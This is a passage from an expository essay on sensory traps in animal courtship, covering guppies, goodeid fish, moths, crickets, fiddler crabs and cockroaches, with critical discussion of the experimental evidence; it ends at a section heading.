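An innate attraction can coexist with a learned one. In *Can female guppies learn to like male colours?*, Herdegen-Radwan (2022) trained virgin females to associate either orange or black with food. Twice a day for 13 days, the experimenter placed a coloured sheet of paper against one end of the tank, released brine shrimp larvae there, and added a drop of plain water at the other end. For the next three days, both colours were shown but only one signalled food. The females then chose between animated males on screens at either end of a tank.

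Before training, the females showed no overall preference for orange or black, even though an earlier study had found a preference for orange in the wild population they descended from. The laboratory stock may have lost this preference, or the animations may not have been lifelike enough to bring it out. After training, females that had learned to associate orange with food spent a larger share of their time near all-orange males than females trained on black did (*p* = 0.008).

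The effect was weaker when the animated males had both orange and black spots, as real males do. The two groups still differed in the expected direction, but the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.065). It was significant in a second analysis that adjusted for the females' preferences before training. However, the experimenter had measured those preferences in only one of the three batches and estimated the rest statistically, so the first analysis is safer to rely on.

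Herdegen-Radwan also let trained females mate with real males, which gives the experiment much of its value. Each pair of females spent three days with one mostly orange male and one mostly black male. Twenty-eight females gave birth, and genetic tests matched 205 of their young to a father. Orange males fathered a larger share of the young when the females had trained on orange. However, the young came from only 19 tanks, and two females in the same tank may have copied each other's choice, so the effective sample size is smaller than 205.

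In both tests, most of the effect came from females trained on orange. Females trained on black did not significantly prefer black males, either on screen or in the tank. Herdegen-Radwan suggests that guppies may be more sensitive to orange than to black and so learn it more easily, and that orange males may be better at competing for fertilizations. An existing bias towards orange could also make a preference for it easier to learn, in which case the innate and learned attractions would reinforce each other.

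A female characin seems to treat a male's flag as food. By contrast, guppies that had learned to expect food near a sheet of orange paper applied the lesson to orange males, which neither looked like paper nor offered food. They apparently learned something like "orange is good" and applied it to anything orange. That makes the preference easy to redirect. If the orange food disappeared from a stream, the learned part of the preference could vanish within a generation, while the innate part might take much longer to evolve away.

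Learning can't explain the original differences between populations, because Rodd's fish all grew up on the same food. But through learning, feeding can influence mating in guppies without any genetic change. If the same food persists for many generations, each generation of females can learn the same preference, and males with more of the food's colour will keep having more offspring.

### Orange as a sign of condition

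In 1980, before anyone proposed the fruit hypothesis, Endler suggested that females use orange spots to judge a male's health and ability to find food. Spot size is largely inherited, but colour saturation depends on the carotenoids a male eats and how many parasites he carries. On this view, orange is an honest signal, and its resemblance to fruit may be a coincidence.

Grether reported in 2000 that populations have not evolved stronger preferences in streams where carotenoids are scarce. This result fits poorly with this view and was one reason to look for another explanation. The later diet experiment may explain it. If each female adjusts her preference to the carotenoids she has eaten, populations don't need to evolve different fixed preferences.

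More recent evidence links orange to male vigour. According to UBC, Wouter van der Bijl, Judith Mank and their team bred guppies to be more orange over three generations. The more colourful males were up to twice as sexually active. They displayed more often and for longer, and made more attempts to mate by stealth. Mank suggests that orange males may be healthier and fitter.

A vigorous male is not necessarily a good mate. A male that courts persistently takes up a female's time, and one that mates by stealth bypasses her choice. A male's offspring are a better guide to his value as a mate than his vigor is.

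Herdegen-Radwan, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *What do orange spots reveal about male (and female) guppies?*, bred males for large or small areas of orange. According to their data description, *Selection experiment on guppy ornamental traits*, they kept four independent lines in each direction for six generations, choosing about 25 males each time and picking females at random. The results imply that a female who prefers orange males can have more successful sons, but that her young are no more likely to survive. This fits Fisher's idea of attractive sons better than the idea that orange indicates general health.

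Female preference also changed in these lines, even though the researchers selected only on male spots. They attribute this to the kind of genetic correlation that Fisherian runaway depends on. A guppy's mate preference is therefore genetically tied to the ornament as well as to feeding, and selection can alter it through either. It would be useful to know whether fish from these lines also respond differently to orange food.

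The preference may still have begun with fruit and then lasted because orange males father successful sons. The condition hypothesis mainly challenges the idea that food still controls the preference.

### Prawns with orange spots

Like male guppies, some of the prawns that eat guppies may benefit from the attraction to orange. These prawns have orange spots on their pincers. Richards, in *How Prawns Lure Prey*, describes research suggesting that guppies are drawn to the spots and become less wary when they see them, which may let the prawns get closer.

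The harm here is much clearer than in mating. A female who approaches an orange male may still have successful sons, but a guppy of either sex that approaches a prawn's orange pincer gains nothing and may die. Rodd and colleagues did not consider the prawns at their study sites serious predators of guppies, so the loss may be small compared with the value of finding a rare and nutritious fruit before other fish do.

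### Bowerbirds that keep food and decoration apart

If food colours often give rise to mate preferences, the same match should turn up in other animals that choose mates by colour, such as satin bowerbirds. The male builds an avenue of sticks, called a bower, and decorates the ground around it with coloured objects, especially blue ones. Females visit several bowers before choosing a mate.

Gerald Borgia and Jason Keagy tested the idea in 2006 by comparing the birds' colour preferences for decorations and for food. The more the birds favoured a colour in decorations, the less they tended to favour it in food, which is the opposite of what a shared bias would produce. Borgia and Keagy concluded that the results did not support sensory drive.

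Like the hunger test on the mites, the bowerbird experiment is better evidence about what controls the preference now than about how it began. Selection might even have favored separating food and decoration preferences, since a visiting bird could be tempted to eat a decoration that looks like food. But a hypothesis that can explain both a match and a mismatch between the two preferences needs independent evidence that they were once linked, and this experiment provides none.

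## Goodeid fish and the yellow tail band

In goodeids, unlike in bowerbirds, there is some evidence that responses to food and to mates were once linked. Goodeids are a family of about 40 small freshwater fish species, most of them from central Mexico. The two responses still seem to be linked in some species, but have become largely separate in others. Males of several species have a yellow band along the end of the tail, and in some of these a black band next to it makes the yellow stand out. When the tail ripples, the yellow band looks like a quivering worm or damselfly larva, and it is about as long as one.

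The band occurs in only a few species, but in the simplest history that fits the goodeid family tree, it evolved either seven times, or six times with one loss. So many origins would make sense if goodeids were already attracted to things that look like the band, because the first male in any lineage with a little yellow on his tail would then have had an advantage. The repeated origins could also just mean that a yellow tail edge is easy for a goodeid to grow.

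### Four experiments on six species

Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramírez, of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, published four experiments on the band in 2005. They used six species and scored each by how strongly the yellow at the end of the male's tail contrasted with the strip beside it.

| Species | Male's tail | Band score | Did the fish bite a banded tail? |
|---|---|---|---|
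| *Characodon audax* | Black, no band | 0.55 | Yes |
| *Xenotoca eiseni* | No band, fins slightly orange | 0.39 | Yes |
| *Xenoophorus captivus* | Faint band | 1.84 | Yes |
| *Xenotoca variata* | Conspicuous band | 3.57 | Not their own species' band, but they bit brighter ones |
| *Chapalichthys pardalis* | Conspicuous band | 5.68 | No |
| *Ameca splendens* | Most conspicuous band | 7.96 | Rarely, but often in pilot trials with a real larva present |

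The first experiment tested female preference. Each female had five minutes with two males in neighbouring compartments, and the researchers recorded how often and how long she came within a body length of each. In the three species with conspicuous bands, they paired a male with a strong natural band with one whose band was weak. They also tested all six species with bands painted on in nail varnish. Females of every species spent significantly more time near the male with the conspicuous band. Macías Garcia and Ramírez concluded that the preference is older than the band, since it exists even in species whose males have never had one.

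For the feeding test, the researchers kept fish without food for a day, then showed them two live fish in small green boxes with only their tails sticking out. One tail had a band, and a motor rocked the boxes to keep both tails moving. Fish of the species without conspicuous bands bit the banded tail. Males did so about as much as females, which is hard to explain as mate choice, as was the male guppies' pecking at orange discs.

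In the third experiment, *C. audax* could choose between a banded tail and a real damselfly larva as long as the band. The fish approached and attacked the tail before the larva (*p* = 0.007), so an imitation can apparently draw a stronger response than the real thing. But the researchers tested these fish in groups, so some may have followed others. The tail was also a large moving object with the band at its edge, so the result doesn't show that the yellow alone made the difference.

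The last experiment measured how much the band harms males. Among *A. splendens* from outdoor ponds, males had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres from the end of the tail, roughly 12 per cent of the band. Females had lost 1.6 square millimetres, roughly 4 per cent of the matching area, which was about the same size. The researchers then clipped the tails of 12 males and weighed the fish for two months. The males that regrew more tissue lost more weight, though the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

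### Less biting, the same attraction

Across the six species, the feeding response falls as the band becomes more elaborate, while the females' attraction to banded males remains strong. The clearest example is *C. pardalis*, which did not bite even the bands of *A. splendens*, though these are more conspicuous than those of its own males. The females still preferred banded males, so they are probably no longer attracted to the band as food. In the Tripp Trace guppies, the mate preference apparently disappeared instead.

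What attracted females in the species without bands is less clear. Time spent near a male is a common measure of sexual interest, and in another goodeid it does predict mating, but fish also spend time near food. *C. audax*, *X. eiseni* and *X. captivus* all bit at banded tails, so hunger might explain some or all of their apparent sexual response. Even so, the attraction could have come before the band, because a sensory trap needs only an attraction of some kind. But the feeding and sexual responses would have separated in a different way. There would have been only a feeding response at first, and a sexual one would have developed later in species whose males had bands, rather than a sexual response surviving while the feeding response faded. Repeating the preference test with hungry and fed females, as Amcoff and Kolm did with characins, would help settle this.

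The six species are also related, so they don't count as six independent cases. The three with conspicuous bands belong to the same branch of the family tree. If their common ancestor had already lost most of its interest in biting yellow bands, a single change could explain much of the trend. The band evolved many times, but nobody has tested whether biting declined after each origin.

Diet is another complication, since *A. splendens* eats mostly plants. A fish that seldom hunts larvae has less reason to bite something that looks like one, whether or not its ancestors ever mistook a male's tail for food. The feeding response hasn't disappeared completely, since *A. splendens* often bit the band in pilot trials when a real larva was also present. Perhaps seeing prey prompts the fish to hunt, and it then mistakes the band for food again.

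### A higher threshold or a better eye

Biting could have declined in two ways. The fish could have evolved a higher threshold, so that an object has to be brighter or more larva-like before they treat it as food. The chase-away model, in which females become harder to stimulate and males evolve stronger signals in response, predicts this kind of resistance. However, a higher threshold would also make the fish ignore some real larvae. Alternatively, the fish could have become better at telling a band from a larva.

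*X. variata* provides the most direct evidence. These fish did not bite the bands of their own species, but they visited the more conspicuous tails of *C. pardalis* and *A. splendens* for longer and more often, and bit them more (*p* = 0.04), as a higher threshold predicts. However, this would also happen if *X. variata* had become good at recognising its own males' bands and was less good at recognising those of other species. The refusal of *C. pardalis* to bite the brightest bands could likewise reflect either a very high threshold or good discrimination.

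Macías Garcia and Ramírez favoured the idea that females had separated the two responses, which would let them keep eating a common kind of prey. Ramírez likewise concluded in a thesis, *Evolución de un atributo sexual mediante la explotación de un sesgo sensorial* (Ramírez Carrillo, 2003), that the fish still respond to real food after the separation. A general loss of interest in yellow wriggling things would not fit that conclusion. A fairer test would offer every species real larvae ranging from drab to conspicuous. If the threshold has risen, fish from species with elaborate bands should ignore the drab larvae that their relatives eat.

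### What the band costs females

If females evolved to stop biting, biting must have harmed them in some way. Goodeids give birth to live young and nourish their embryos during pregnancy, so a pregnant female that chases tails instead of larvae misses food when she especially needs it. In *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012) reported that females exposed to the food-like ornament foraged less efficiently when hunting food that looked like it, and that the effect was larger in some species than in others.

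*Coevolución antagonista* (Saldívar Lemus 2010), an earlier thesis that Macías Garcia supervised, describes the same kind of experiment in detail. Saldívar Lemus used 15 pregnant females from each of the six species. Each female spent a week alone in a tank with plastic plants and five damselfly larvae, which the experimenter replaced as she ate them. Two males with conspicuous bands, either *C. pardalis* or *A. splendens*, swam in the next tank. The *X. eiseni* females did worst. They spent about 20 per cent of the observed time watching or following the males and less than 1 per cent looking for food, and they lost almost 10 per cent of their weight in the week.

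To check that the band was responsible, Saldívar Lemus repeated the experiment with ten *X. eiseni* females and *X. captivus* males, whose bands barely show. The females now spent only 2.4 per cent of their time on the males and about 11 per cent looking for food, and they lost roughly half as much weight. They ate 0.65 larvae a day instead of 0.58, which was not a significant increase. Saldívar Lemus suggests that the females next to banded males lost more weight mainly because they wasted energy swimming after them, constantly changing speed and direction.

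This is better evidence of harm to the receiver than anyone has for the mite or the characin. However, the two sets of males came from different species, so they differed in more than their bands. Painting over the bands of the same males would have been a cleaner control. The females also couldn't reach the males or get away from them for a week, whereas a wild female might bite once and swim off. The figures probably overstate the harm in nature, but they suggest what could happen when banded males first appear among females with no resistance.

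The comparison between species is much weaker evidence. If resistance evolved where bands are elaborate, females of those species should cope better. Across four species, from *X. eiseni* up to *C. pardalis*, females ate more larvae and lost less weight in species with more conspicuous bands. The thesis gives these perfect rankings a probability below 0.001, but that can't be right. Four species can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect ranking in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

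The four species are also a selected sample. Saldívar Lemus excluded *C. audax* and *A. splendens* because their results did not fit the prediction and their ecology seemed to explain why. *C. audax*, which has no band and no apparent resistance, ate almost 16 larvae a week and lost practically no weight. *A. splendens*, which has the most elaborate band, lost over 9 per cent of its weight. With both species included, the rank correlation between band and weight loss is about −0.09, close to zero.

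The reasons for leaving them out are plausible, but they came after the results. *C. audax* split from the others about 15 million years ago, and Saldívar Lemus noticed that it seems to hunt more by movement than by colour, so it could find a larva at the slightest twitch. This is the same species that attacked a tail before a larva when Macías Garcia and Ramírez tested it, so a fish can fall for the imitation and still feed perfectly well. (The motor that rocked the tail may have had something to do with it.)

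*A. splendens* eats plants, and the suggestion is that it went hungry in a tank with only plastic ones. When Saldívar Lemus tested this by adding pondweed, average weight loss fell from 9.3 to 6 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Saldívar Lemus also proposes that the species escaped the trap by changing its diet, so that the band no longer interferes with finding food. That is possible, but it is a large effect to attribute to a tail band. A species could start eating plants for many other reasons, and the band would then interfere less with feeding as a side effect.

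There is therefore reasonable evidence of a disadvantage to females, at least in *X. eiseni*. The idea that this disadvantage drove females of other species to evolve resistance is still mostly an inference from the 2005 results.

### From trap to honest signal

Macías Garcia and Ramírez also argued that the band began as a sensory trap and became an honest signal. Their reasoning is attractive. Once females stop mistaking the band for food, males can no longer rely on that mistake to attract them. But the band is a burden to maintain, so perhaps only a male in good condition can keep a large, bright one. A female who prefers such males would then be choosing for good condition, which matters to her offspring, so selection would maintain the preference even though it began as an error.

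Their experiments support only part of this. They showed that males lose tissue from the band and that regrowing a tail takes energy. They did not show that healthier males have better bands, or that a female gains anything by choosing one. These losses alone don't make the band an honest signal. If every male lost the same amount of tail whatever his condition, a female couldn't use the band to judge his health. The yellow may also require carotenoids, as a guppy's orange does, which could link it to diet and health, but this too was a suggestion rather than a result.

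The bite marks are also a difficulty, because Macías Garcia and Ramírez treat them as a harm of having the band but measured them in *A. splendens*, which is supposed to have largely stopped treating the band as food. Perhaps the fish still bite when they are hunting, as the pilot trials suggest, and the separation is incomplete. Or perhaps males damage each other's tails in fights. If the bites come from hunting, the harm that is meant to keep the signal honest would shrink as females got better at telling tails from larvae.

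Ramírez Carrillo describes the outcome as mutualistic coevolution, in which the ornament persists because females benefit from choosing males that have it. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, called the idea that cheats could become honest an "intriguing possibility", which is about right. The change from biting to not biting is much better supported than the change from deception to honesty.

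Later work on goodeids has not filled the gap, but it shows that females look at more than the band. Martínez Melchor (2025), in *La elección femenina de pareja en el pez Xenotoca variata a través*, found that *X. variata* females prefer males that have more iridescent scales and reflect more light. If those scales reveal a male's condition, a female could choose well even if the band did not, so a study of the band's honesty would have to measure both. Males also face other risks from courtship. Ávila, Valero and Macías-Garcia, in *Componentes conductuales del cortejo incrementan la exposición a parásitos en el pez*, link courtship behaviour to greater exposure to parasites in *X. captivus*, whose band is barely visible. Méndez-Janovitz, Gonzalez-Voyer and Macías Garcia (2019), in *Sexually selected sexual selection*, argue that as females make ornaments and courtship more burdensome for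 males, males should become choosier about their mates.

### A second cue in the sea lamprey

Separation is better understood in the sea lamprey, a jawless fish that migrates into streams to spawn. Migrating females navigate these streams partly by the smell of lamprey larvae. Mature males release 3kPZS, one of the compounds in that smell, and it attracts females to them. *Female sea lamprey shift orientation toward a conspecific chemical cue to escape* (2015) treats this as a sensory trap and suggests that the two responses can become separate when responding the same way in both settings is harmful. For example, a female that is ready to spawn wastes time if she swims to a patch of larvae.

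Females avoid this mistake by using a second compound, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males do not, and spawning females avoid the larval mixture. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* describes stream tests in which migrating females responded alike to mixtures typical of larvae and of males. So the original response stayed the same, and females became selective only at spawning, when a mistake would mean missing a mate. The male's smell now reliably leads a spawning female to a male rather than to larvae, though not necessarily to a good male.

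Nobody has identified a matching cue in goodeids, but in the feeding test the boxes hid everything except the tails, and *C. pardalis* still didn't bite. So if these fish recognise the band as something other than food, they must be able to do it without seeing the male's body or courtship, from the tail itself or perhaps from a smell in the water.

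## Courtship signals built on escape responses: moths, crickets and fiddler crabs

Males that resemble larvae, ants or fruit can draw hungry females closer, but other males court by triggering responses to predators. Females of some moths respond to a male's song as they would to a hunting bat, and the response helps him mate, even though resembling a predator seems a poor way to court. Male fiddler crabs build structures that females approach as if for cover. We might expect biases of this kind to be especially hard to lose, because ignoring a real predator can be fatal, while an animal that misses a meal can usually find another.

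### How moths came to hear bats

Bats find flying insects by making ultrasonic calls, which are too high for people to hear, and listening for the echoes. Many moths have ears that pick up these calls. *Moth hearing and sound communication* (Nakano, Takanashi and Surlykke, 2014) reports that a moth can hear a bat from about 20 to 100 metres away, while the bat can detect the moth at only 1 to 10 metres. The bat's range is shorter because it has to pick up a faint echo, while the moth hears the call itself.

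A moth's response to a bat depends on how near the bat seems. *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth* (Nakano and Mason, 2018) describes flying moths that turn slightly when the bat's pulses are faint and infrequent, and fly erratically when the pulses are loud and frequent. As a last resort, many moths stop flying and drop to the ground, though the lucerne moth never did so in the paper's tests. A moth sitting on a plant can keep still, which makes it harder for the bat to target. Some males exploit this freezing response in courtship.

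The evidence that the bias came before the signal is stronger here than for mites or guppies. Moths evolved ears at least five times, on body parts including the thorax, abdomen and mouthparts, but all are most sensitive at roughly 20 to 60 kilohertz, where most bats call. In one large group, the Noctuoidea, the ear evolved only once but the organs males use to sing evolved several times on different parts of the body, so the ancestors of these singers could evidently hear long before they could sing.

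Nakano and colleagues also cite the silence of most moths as evidence that hearing evolved for detecting bats. This evidence is weaker, because they report in the same review that when researchers listened closely to 13 species, males of nine produced very quiet ultrasound beside a female.

Some moths no longer meet bats, because they live on remote islands or fly by day or in winter, and their hearing is less sensitive. This is close to a natural experiment on whether the bias is stable once its original function is gone. The bias seems to last only while there are bats to avoid.

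Where bats remain, hearing can stay much the same while songs change. *Variation in Courtship Ultrasounds of Three Ostrinia Moths with Different Sex Pheromones* (Takanashi, Nakano and colleagues, 2010) compared three closely related species. One sings mainly near 50 kilohertz, in groups of pulses, while the songs of the other two centre on about 40 kilohertz and come in pairs of pulses. The species did not differ significantly in the frequencies they hear best or in the quietest sound they can hear.

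### Songs that make females freeze

One of the three species is the Asian corn borer, *Ostrinia furnacalis*. The female releases a scent that attracts males from a distance. When a male comes within about a centimetre of her, he rubs special scales on his wings against scales on his thorax. This produces a song too quiet for her to hear from more than three centimetres away. She stops moving, and he tries to mate.

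In 2013, Nakano's team published an experiment on why the female stops. They removed the males' sound-producing scales, put these muted males with females, and played sounds through a loudspeaker. Females accepted the muted males more often when they heard either a recorded male song or simulated calls of the big brown bat or the greater horseshoe bat. The team had found the same in another moth, *Spodoptera litura*, in 2010.

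Nakano and colleagues conclude that these females do not distinguish song from bat calls, and suggest that a female takes the faint song for a distant bat. But the bat calls were much louder than the songs. At the ear of a female corn borer, the calls measured 74 decibels and the song 46, a difference of about 25 times in sound pressure. The experiment therefore shows that both sounds produce the same useful result for the male, but a female may hear a difference and keep still in either case because that is the safer response.

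Tests on flying moths support the link with bats. Corn borers of both sexes dropped or dodged when they heard male song played at more than 70 decibels, just as they did for bat calls. No male sings that loudly, so this would not happen in nature. But the males' reaction is hard to explain except as an escape response, because males have no reason to treat another male's song as an invitation to mate.

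The best figures on how much the song helps come from the European corn borer. Takanashi and colleagues painted nail polish over the sound-producing scales of some males and, as a control, over ordinary scales on others. Of the 27 males that could still sing normally, 20 mated (74 per cent), compared with 11 of the 26 muted males (42 per cent). A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Still, so many muted males mated that the song is far from essential. It probably works more by keeping a receptive female from leaving than by overcoming an unwilling female's resistance.

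### Deceptive songs and true songs

The 2013 study compared the Asian corn borer with a Japanese lichen moth, *Eilema japonica*. Female lichen moths accept a mate when they hear male song but not when they hear bat calls. Nakano and colleagues call the lichen moth's song a "true" mating signal and the corn borer's song "deceptive".

Yong reports in *Moth Mating Calls Linked to Bats* Nakano's hypothesis that bats influenced which kind of song each species evolved. The first songs were probably accidental noises, made as males fanned their wings to spread or detect scent. If the noise happened to resemble a bat call, females froze and noisy males mated more often. Selection could then favour the noise without females evolving a preference for any particular song pattern. If the noise didn't resemble a bat call, females wouldn't have frozen, but they could distinguish it from danger. Females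 and males could then evolve together, with females favouring particular songs.

This plausibly explains how a small initial difference could determine whether a response later splits in two. But the two species differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A proper test would need many singing species, a measure of how closely each song resembles the calls of local bats, and a family tree to show which cases evolved independently.

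A single song can also do both jobs. The male yellow peach moth hovers around a female and produces a series of short pulses, each about 28 milliseconds long, followed by one long pulse. The short pulses resemble the calls of a horseshoe bat closing in on prey, and they make other males stop flying towards the female. The long pulse makes her raise her wings, which she must do before he can mate. Any ultrasonic pulse longer than about 200 milliseconds has this effect. So the bat-like part of the song seems to be aimed at his rivals rather than at the female.

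### What a frozen female loses

A female corn borer who freezes at a male's song gets no protection, because there is no bat. She also gives up some choice, because if any bat-like sound will hold her in place, she can't use the song to pick out a better male. But she was already releasing scent to attract a mate, so whether she loses by mating with him depends on whether she would otherwise have met a better male. The playback experiments did not measure this.

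The female probably loses very little time. *Loudness–Duration Tradeoff*, a study of courtship songs in 26 moth species, recorded 20 male Asian corn borers, and 18 of the songs ended within ten seconds. Frequent false alarms could be more serious. Chiba University describes research in which moths changed how they flew and laid eggs according to the level of danger in simulated bat calls, and says that certain bat-like sounds can suppress reproduction enough to help protect crops. One male's brief, quiet song is much less disruptive.

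The quietness of the song may even help the female, because a bat that homes in on a singing male also comes within a few centimetres of his mate. Males have their own reasons for singing softly. *Loudness–Duration Tradeoff in Ultrasonic Courtship Songs of Moths* (2019) found that species with louder songs tended to have shorter ones, as we would expect if singers were under pressure to avoid attracting bats, parasites or rivals.

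A female moth that ignored faint bat-like sounds would risk missing a real bat, a much worse mistake than an unwanted mating. If a change in her hearing saved her from ten unwanted matings but made her miss one bat, she would be better off freezing every time, unless those matings did a great deal of harm. She could escape this trade-off only by telling a male's song from a bat's call, as goodeid fish may have evolved to tell a tail band from a larva.

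### Wax moths and the genes for two responses

The lesser wax moth, *Achroia grisella*, can tell male song from bat calls. Males sing loudly from a distance and females walk towards them. When they hear a bat, females stop approaching and males stop singing. Stopping makes sense for a male, because greater horseshoe bats can find him by his song. Approaching a sound is almost the opposite of escaping from it, so if the song began by exploiting fear of bats, the female's behaviour must have changed a great deal.

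Greenfield and Weber examined this discrimination in 2000 and argued that male song had exploited a bias that evolved for avoiding predators. All the sensory cells in a moth's ear are tuned to the same frequency, so a female can't distinguish a male from a bat by pitch, only by loudness and timing. *Ultrasonic communication and sexual selection in wax moths* describes male pulses that last about a ten-thousandth of a second and come in 100 to 120 pairs every second. A bat searching for prey typically calls only about ten times a second, with much longer pulses. Females also prefer louder and faster calls, which makes the most attractive songs even less like a searching bat's calls.

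If song began by exploiting females' response to bats, the same genes should at first have influenced a female's reactions to both bats and males (pleiotropy). *Genetic architecture of sensory exploitation* explains that selection for better discrimination could later have separated the two responses, erasing this evidence of song's origin.

In *Genetic architecture of sensory exploitation*, Alem, Streiff and colleagues (2013) looked for a shared genetic basis for female moths' responses to bat calls and to male song. They mapped quantitative trait loci, stretches of chromosome where inherited differences go with measurable differences in a trait. They found several loci for each response, but no locus for one was on the same chromosome as any locus for the other.

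This is more direct evidence of modularity than any behavioural test on the mites or fish. Moths inherit different chromosomes independently, so selection can change a female's interest in song without changing her fear of bats, at least through these genes. However, the mapping can only detect genes that vary among the moths in the study. Both responses depend on a working ear, and if every moth had the same versions of the genes that build it, the mapping would have missed those shared genes.

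The result is less informative about how the song originated. Alem and colleagues conclude that female responses have changed since the male signal arose, but only "to the extent to which" the song began by sensory exploitation. We would also expect separate genes if the two responses had never been linked, so the same doubt arises here as with the bowerbirds.

### Crickets that give themselves away

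In most crickets, the male sings and the female walks to him. In lebinthine crickets, the male sings and then goes to the female. Hannah ter Hofstede and colleagues described this system in 2015, and *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* (Perez, Christy and Backwell, 2016) summarises it. The male's call is very similar to the high-frequency calls of the bats that hunt these crickets. When a female hears it, she startles and vibrates her legs. This shakes the leaf she is standing on, and the male uses the vibration to find her.

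The female corn borer's stillness helps a male who has already found her, whereas the female cricket's movement helps a more distant male find her. Like the water mite's clutch, this movement gives the male information he would otherwise lack. It doesn't commit her to mating, since he still has to reach her.

The female may benefit because the male does the walking, and a cricket that walks through vegetation in search of a mate is exposed to predators. But a shaking leaf could attract a spider or another predator that senses vibrations. To find out which matters more, researchers could compare how often predators catch females that answer calls and females that search for males.

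A startle that began as a response to bats could since have become a separate response to males, with its own timing and strength. If so, females should respond differently to a male's call and a bat's call of the same loudness. If they respond to both in the same way, males still rely on the original startle response.

### Hoods and pillars on a dangerous mudflat

Fiddler crabs live in crowded colonies on open mud and sand, and each crab normally stays close to its own burrow. A female ready to mate has to leave hers and cross open ground to visit males one after another. The main danger to *Uca terpsichores*, which lives on the Pacific coast of Central America, is the great-tailed grackle, a bird that eats large numbers of crabs.

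Some males of this species build a hood of sand beside the burrow entrance, and males of a related species, *Uca beebei*, build pillars of mud. According to Christy's sensory trap hypothesis, both structures attract a female in the same way as a stone or piece of wood that she might hide behind.

Two findings suggest that the attraction is more general than a preference for certain mates. Christy, Backwell and Schober reported in 2003 that the structures of one species attract crabs of another, and Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2006 that the structures also attract males. It is hard to see how mate choice would explain the males' attraction, as with the male guppies that pecked at orange discs.

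Researchers can also test the females' motive by changing how dangerous the mudflat seems, much as Proctor changed how hungry her mites were. If females approach hoods for safety, a greater threat should make hoods more attractive. Kim, Christy and colleagues tested this with *U. terpsichores* in 2007 and with pillars in 2009, and found that females were more attracted to the structures when the perceived risk was higher. *Why do ovigerous females approach courting males* reports that in a third species, whose males build half-domes, females preferred full-sized domes only when predation risk was high.

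Here danger strengthens a female preference, although it is usually expected to make females less choosy because comparing males takes time. This makes sense if the preferred males are the ones whose burrows a female can find quickly.

Both sexes can gain from the fiddler crab's sensory trap. A female corn borer that freezes at a male's song is avoiding a bat that isn't there, but a female crab that runs to a male's hood, which resembles cover, finds a real burrow at its base. The male gains a visitor, and she gets roughly the shelter that the response evolved to provide. She can also inspect the burrow and leave, so the approach doesn't commit her to a poor mate.

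The evidence that the female benefits is good but indirect, because these experiments measured attraction and not survival. The most useful study would remove hoods from some patches of beach, leave them on others, and count how many wandering females grackles catch in each.

### Does the waving claw advertise quality?

Male fiddler crabs have one enormous claw, which they wave at passing females. On a flat shore, anything that rises above a crab's visual horizon may be a predator, and crabs see vertical movement especially sharply there. A raised claw appears in the same region, so it probably catches a female's attention through a system that evolved for spotting birds, but she walks towards it. Two rarer displays by male *U. terpsichores* still make females take evasive action, so attention and alarm do not appear to be fully separate.

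Perez and colleagues asked whether females also use the wave to judge males. They filmed 28 females in Panama as each approached a courting male, and compared that male with his nearest courting neighbour. The two males did not differ significantly in claw size, in the form of their waves or in how often they drummed on the sand. The chosen male waved less while the female approached, apparently because he was running back to his burrow to lead her in. He was also less likely to start his wave just before his neighbour's, which is odd because females of several other species prefer males that wave first.

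Perez and colleagues concluded that under heavy predation the wave serves mainly as a beacon. This fits the work on hoods, but their sample of 28 pairs was small. A sample can reveal a large difference and still miss a small one, so the two differences they found don't support their argument that the sample must have been large enough to find others. For example, six of the chosen males and two of the neighbours had hoods. This difference was not statistically significant, even though other experiments show that hoods attract females.

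The study also counted a male as chosen once the female reached his burrow, although she might then have looked inside and left. The results therefore concern which males a female visits, and she may well be choosier once she gets there. In many fiddler crabs, the final decision seems to depend on the burrow.

### Females that cannot mate

*Why do ovigerous females approach courting males* separates shelter from mating more cleanly, using the banana fiddler crab of northern Australia. An ovigerous (egg-carrying) female can't mate again until she has released her young, and she normally stays underground. But if another crab evicts her, she has to cross the colony to find an empty burrow, and on the way she walks up to one courting male after another.

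A female fiddler crab probably goes from burrow to burrow so that she always has a known refuge nearby. A crab keeps track of its own movements from the last burrow it visited, so if a bird appears, it can run straight back without searching.

The researchers offered females a choice between two robotic claws. In some trials, one claw waved 16.8 times a minute and the other 4.2 times. In others, both waved at the faster rate, but one waved 0.9 seconds before the other. The table gives the number of females that chose each claw.

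| Choice between two claws | Females seeking a mate | Females carrying eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow, same distance | 35 to 9 | 24 to 10 |
| Leading or following, same distance | 40 to 20 | 21 to 13 |
| Fast at 20 cm or equally fast at 10 cm | 4 to 17 | 6 to 14 |
| Fast at 20 cm or slow at 10 cm | 19 to 3 | 8 to 12 |
| Leading at 20 cm or following at 10 cm | 12 to 10 | 3 to 17 |

Females seeking a mate and egg-carrying females both preferred the fast-waving claw at equal distances. Since egg-carrying females have no use for a mate, this suggests that fast waving makes a male easier to see or find. The study also concludes that only females seeking a mate care which male waves first, so this preference probably evolved for choosing mates.

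The equal-distance trials barely support that second conclusion. Mate-seeking females chose the leading claw 67 per cent of the time, and egg-carrying females 62 per cent. Only the first result was statistically significant, largely because fewer egg-carrying females took part. The trials at different distances are more convincing. About half the mate-seeking females passed a nearer claw to reach the leading one, while nearly all the egg-carrying females still went to the nearer one.

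Fast waving shows a similar pattern. Mate-seeking females would walk the extra ten centimetres for it, but egg-carrying females mostly would not. So a wave that helps any female find shelter seems to have gained extra value for mate-seeking females. Or perhaps females with eggs are more cautious and would go to the nearest burrow whatever the male was doing.

A male fiddler crab wastes effort when he waves at a female carrying eggs. She approaches but can't mate with him, so only she benefits from the signal, by learning the way to his burrow.

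## German cockroaches, sugar baits and failed courtship

Researchers studying moths, goodeids and fiddler crabs have to infer what happened long ago from how living animals behave now. The German cockroach (*Blattella germanica*) is a more recent case. Since the 1980s, poisoned sugar bait has favoured cockroaches that dislike glucose. Females with this dislike live longer where there is bait, but have trouble mating because males court with sugar.

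### A meal that holds the female in place

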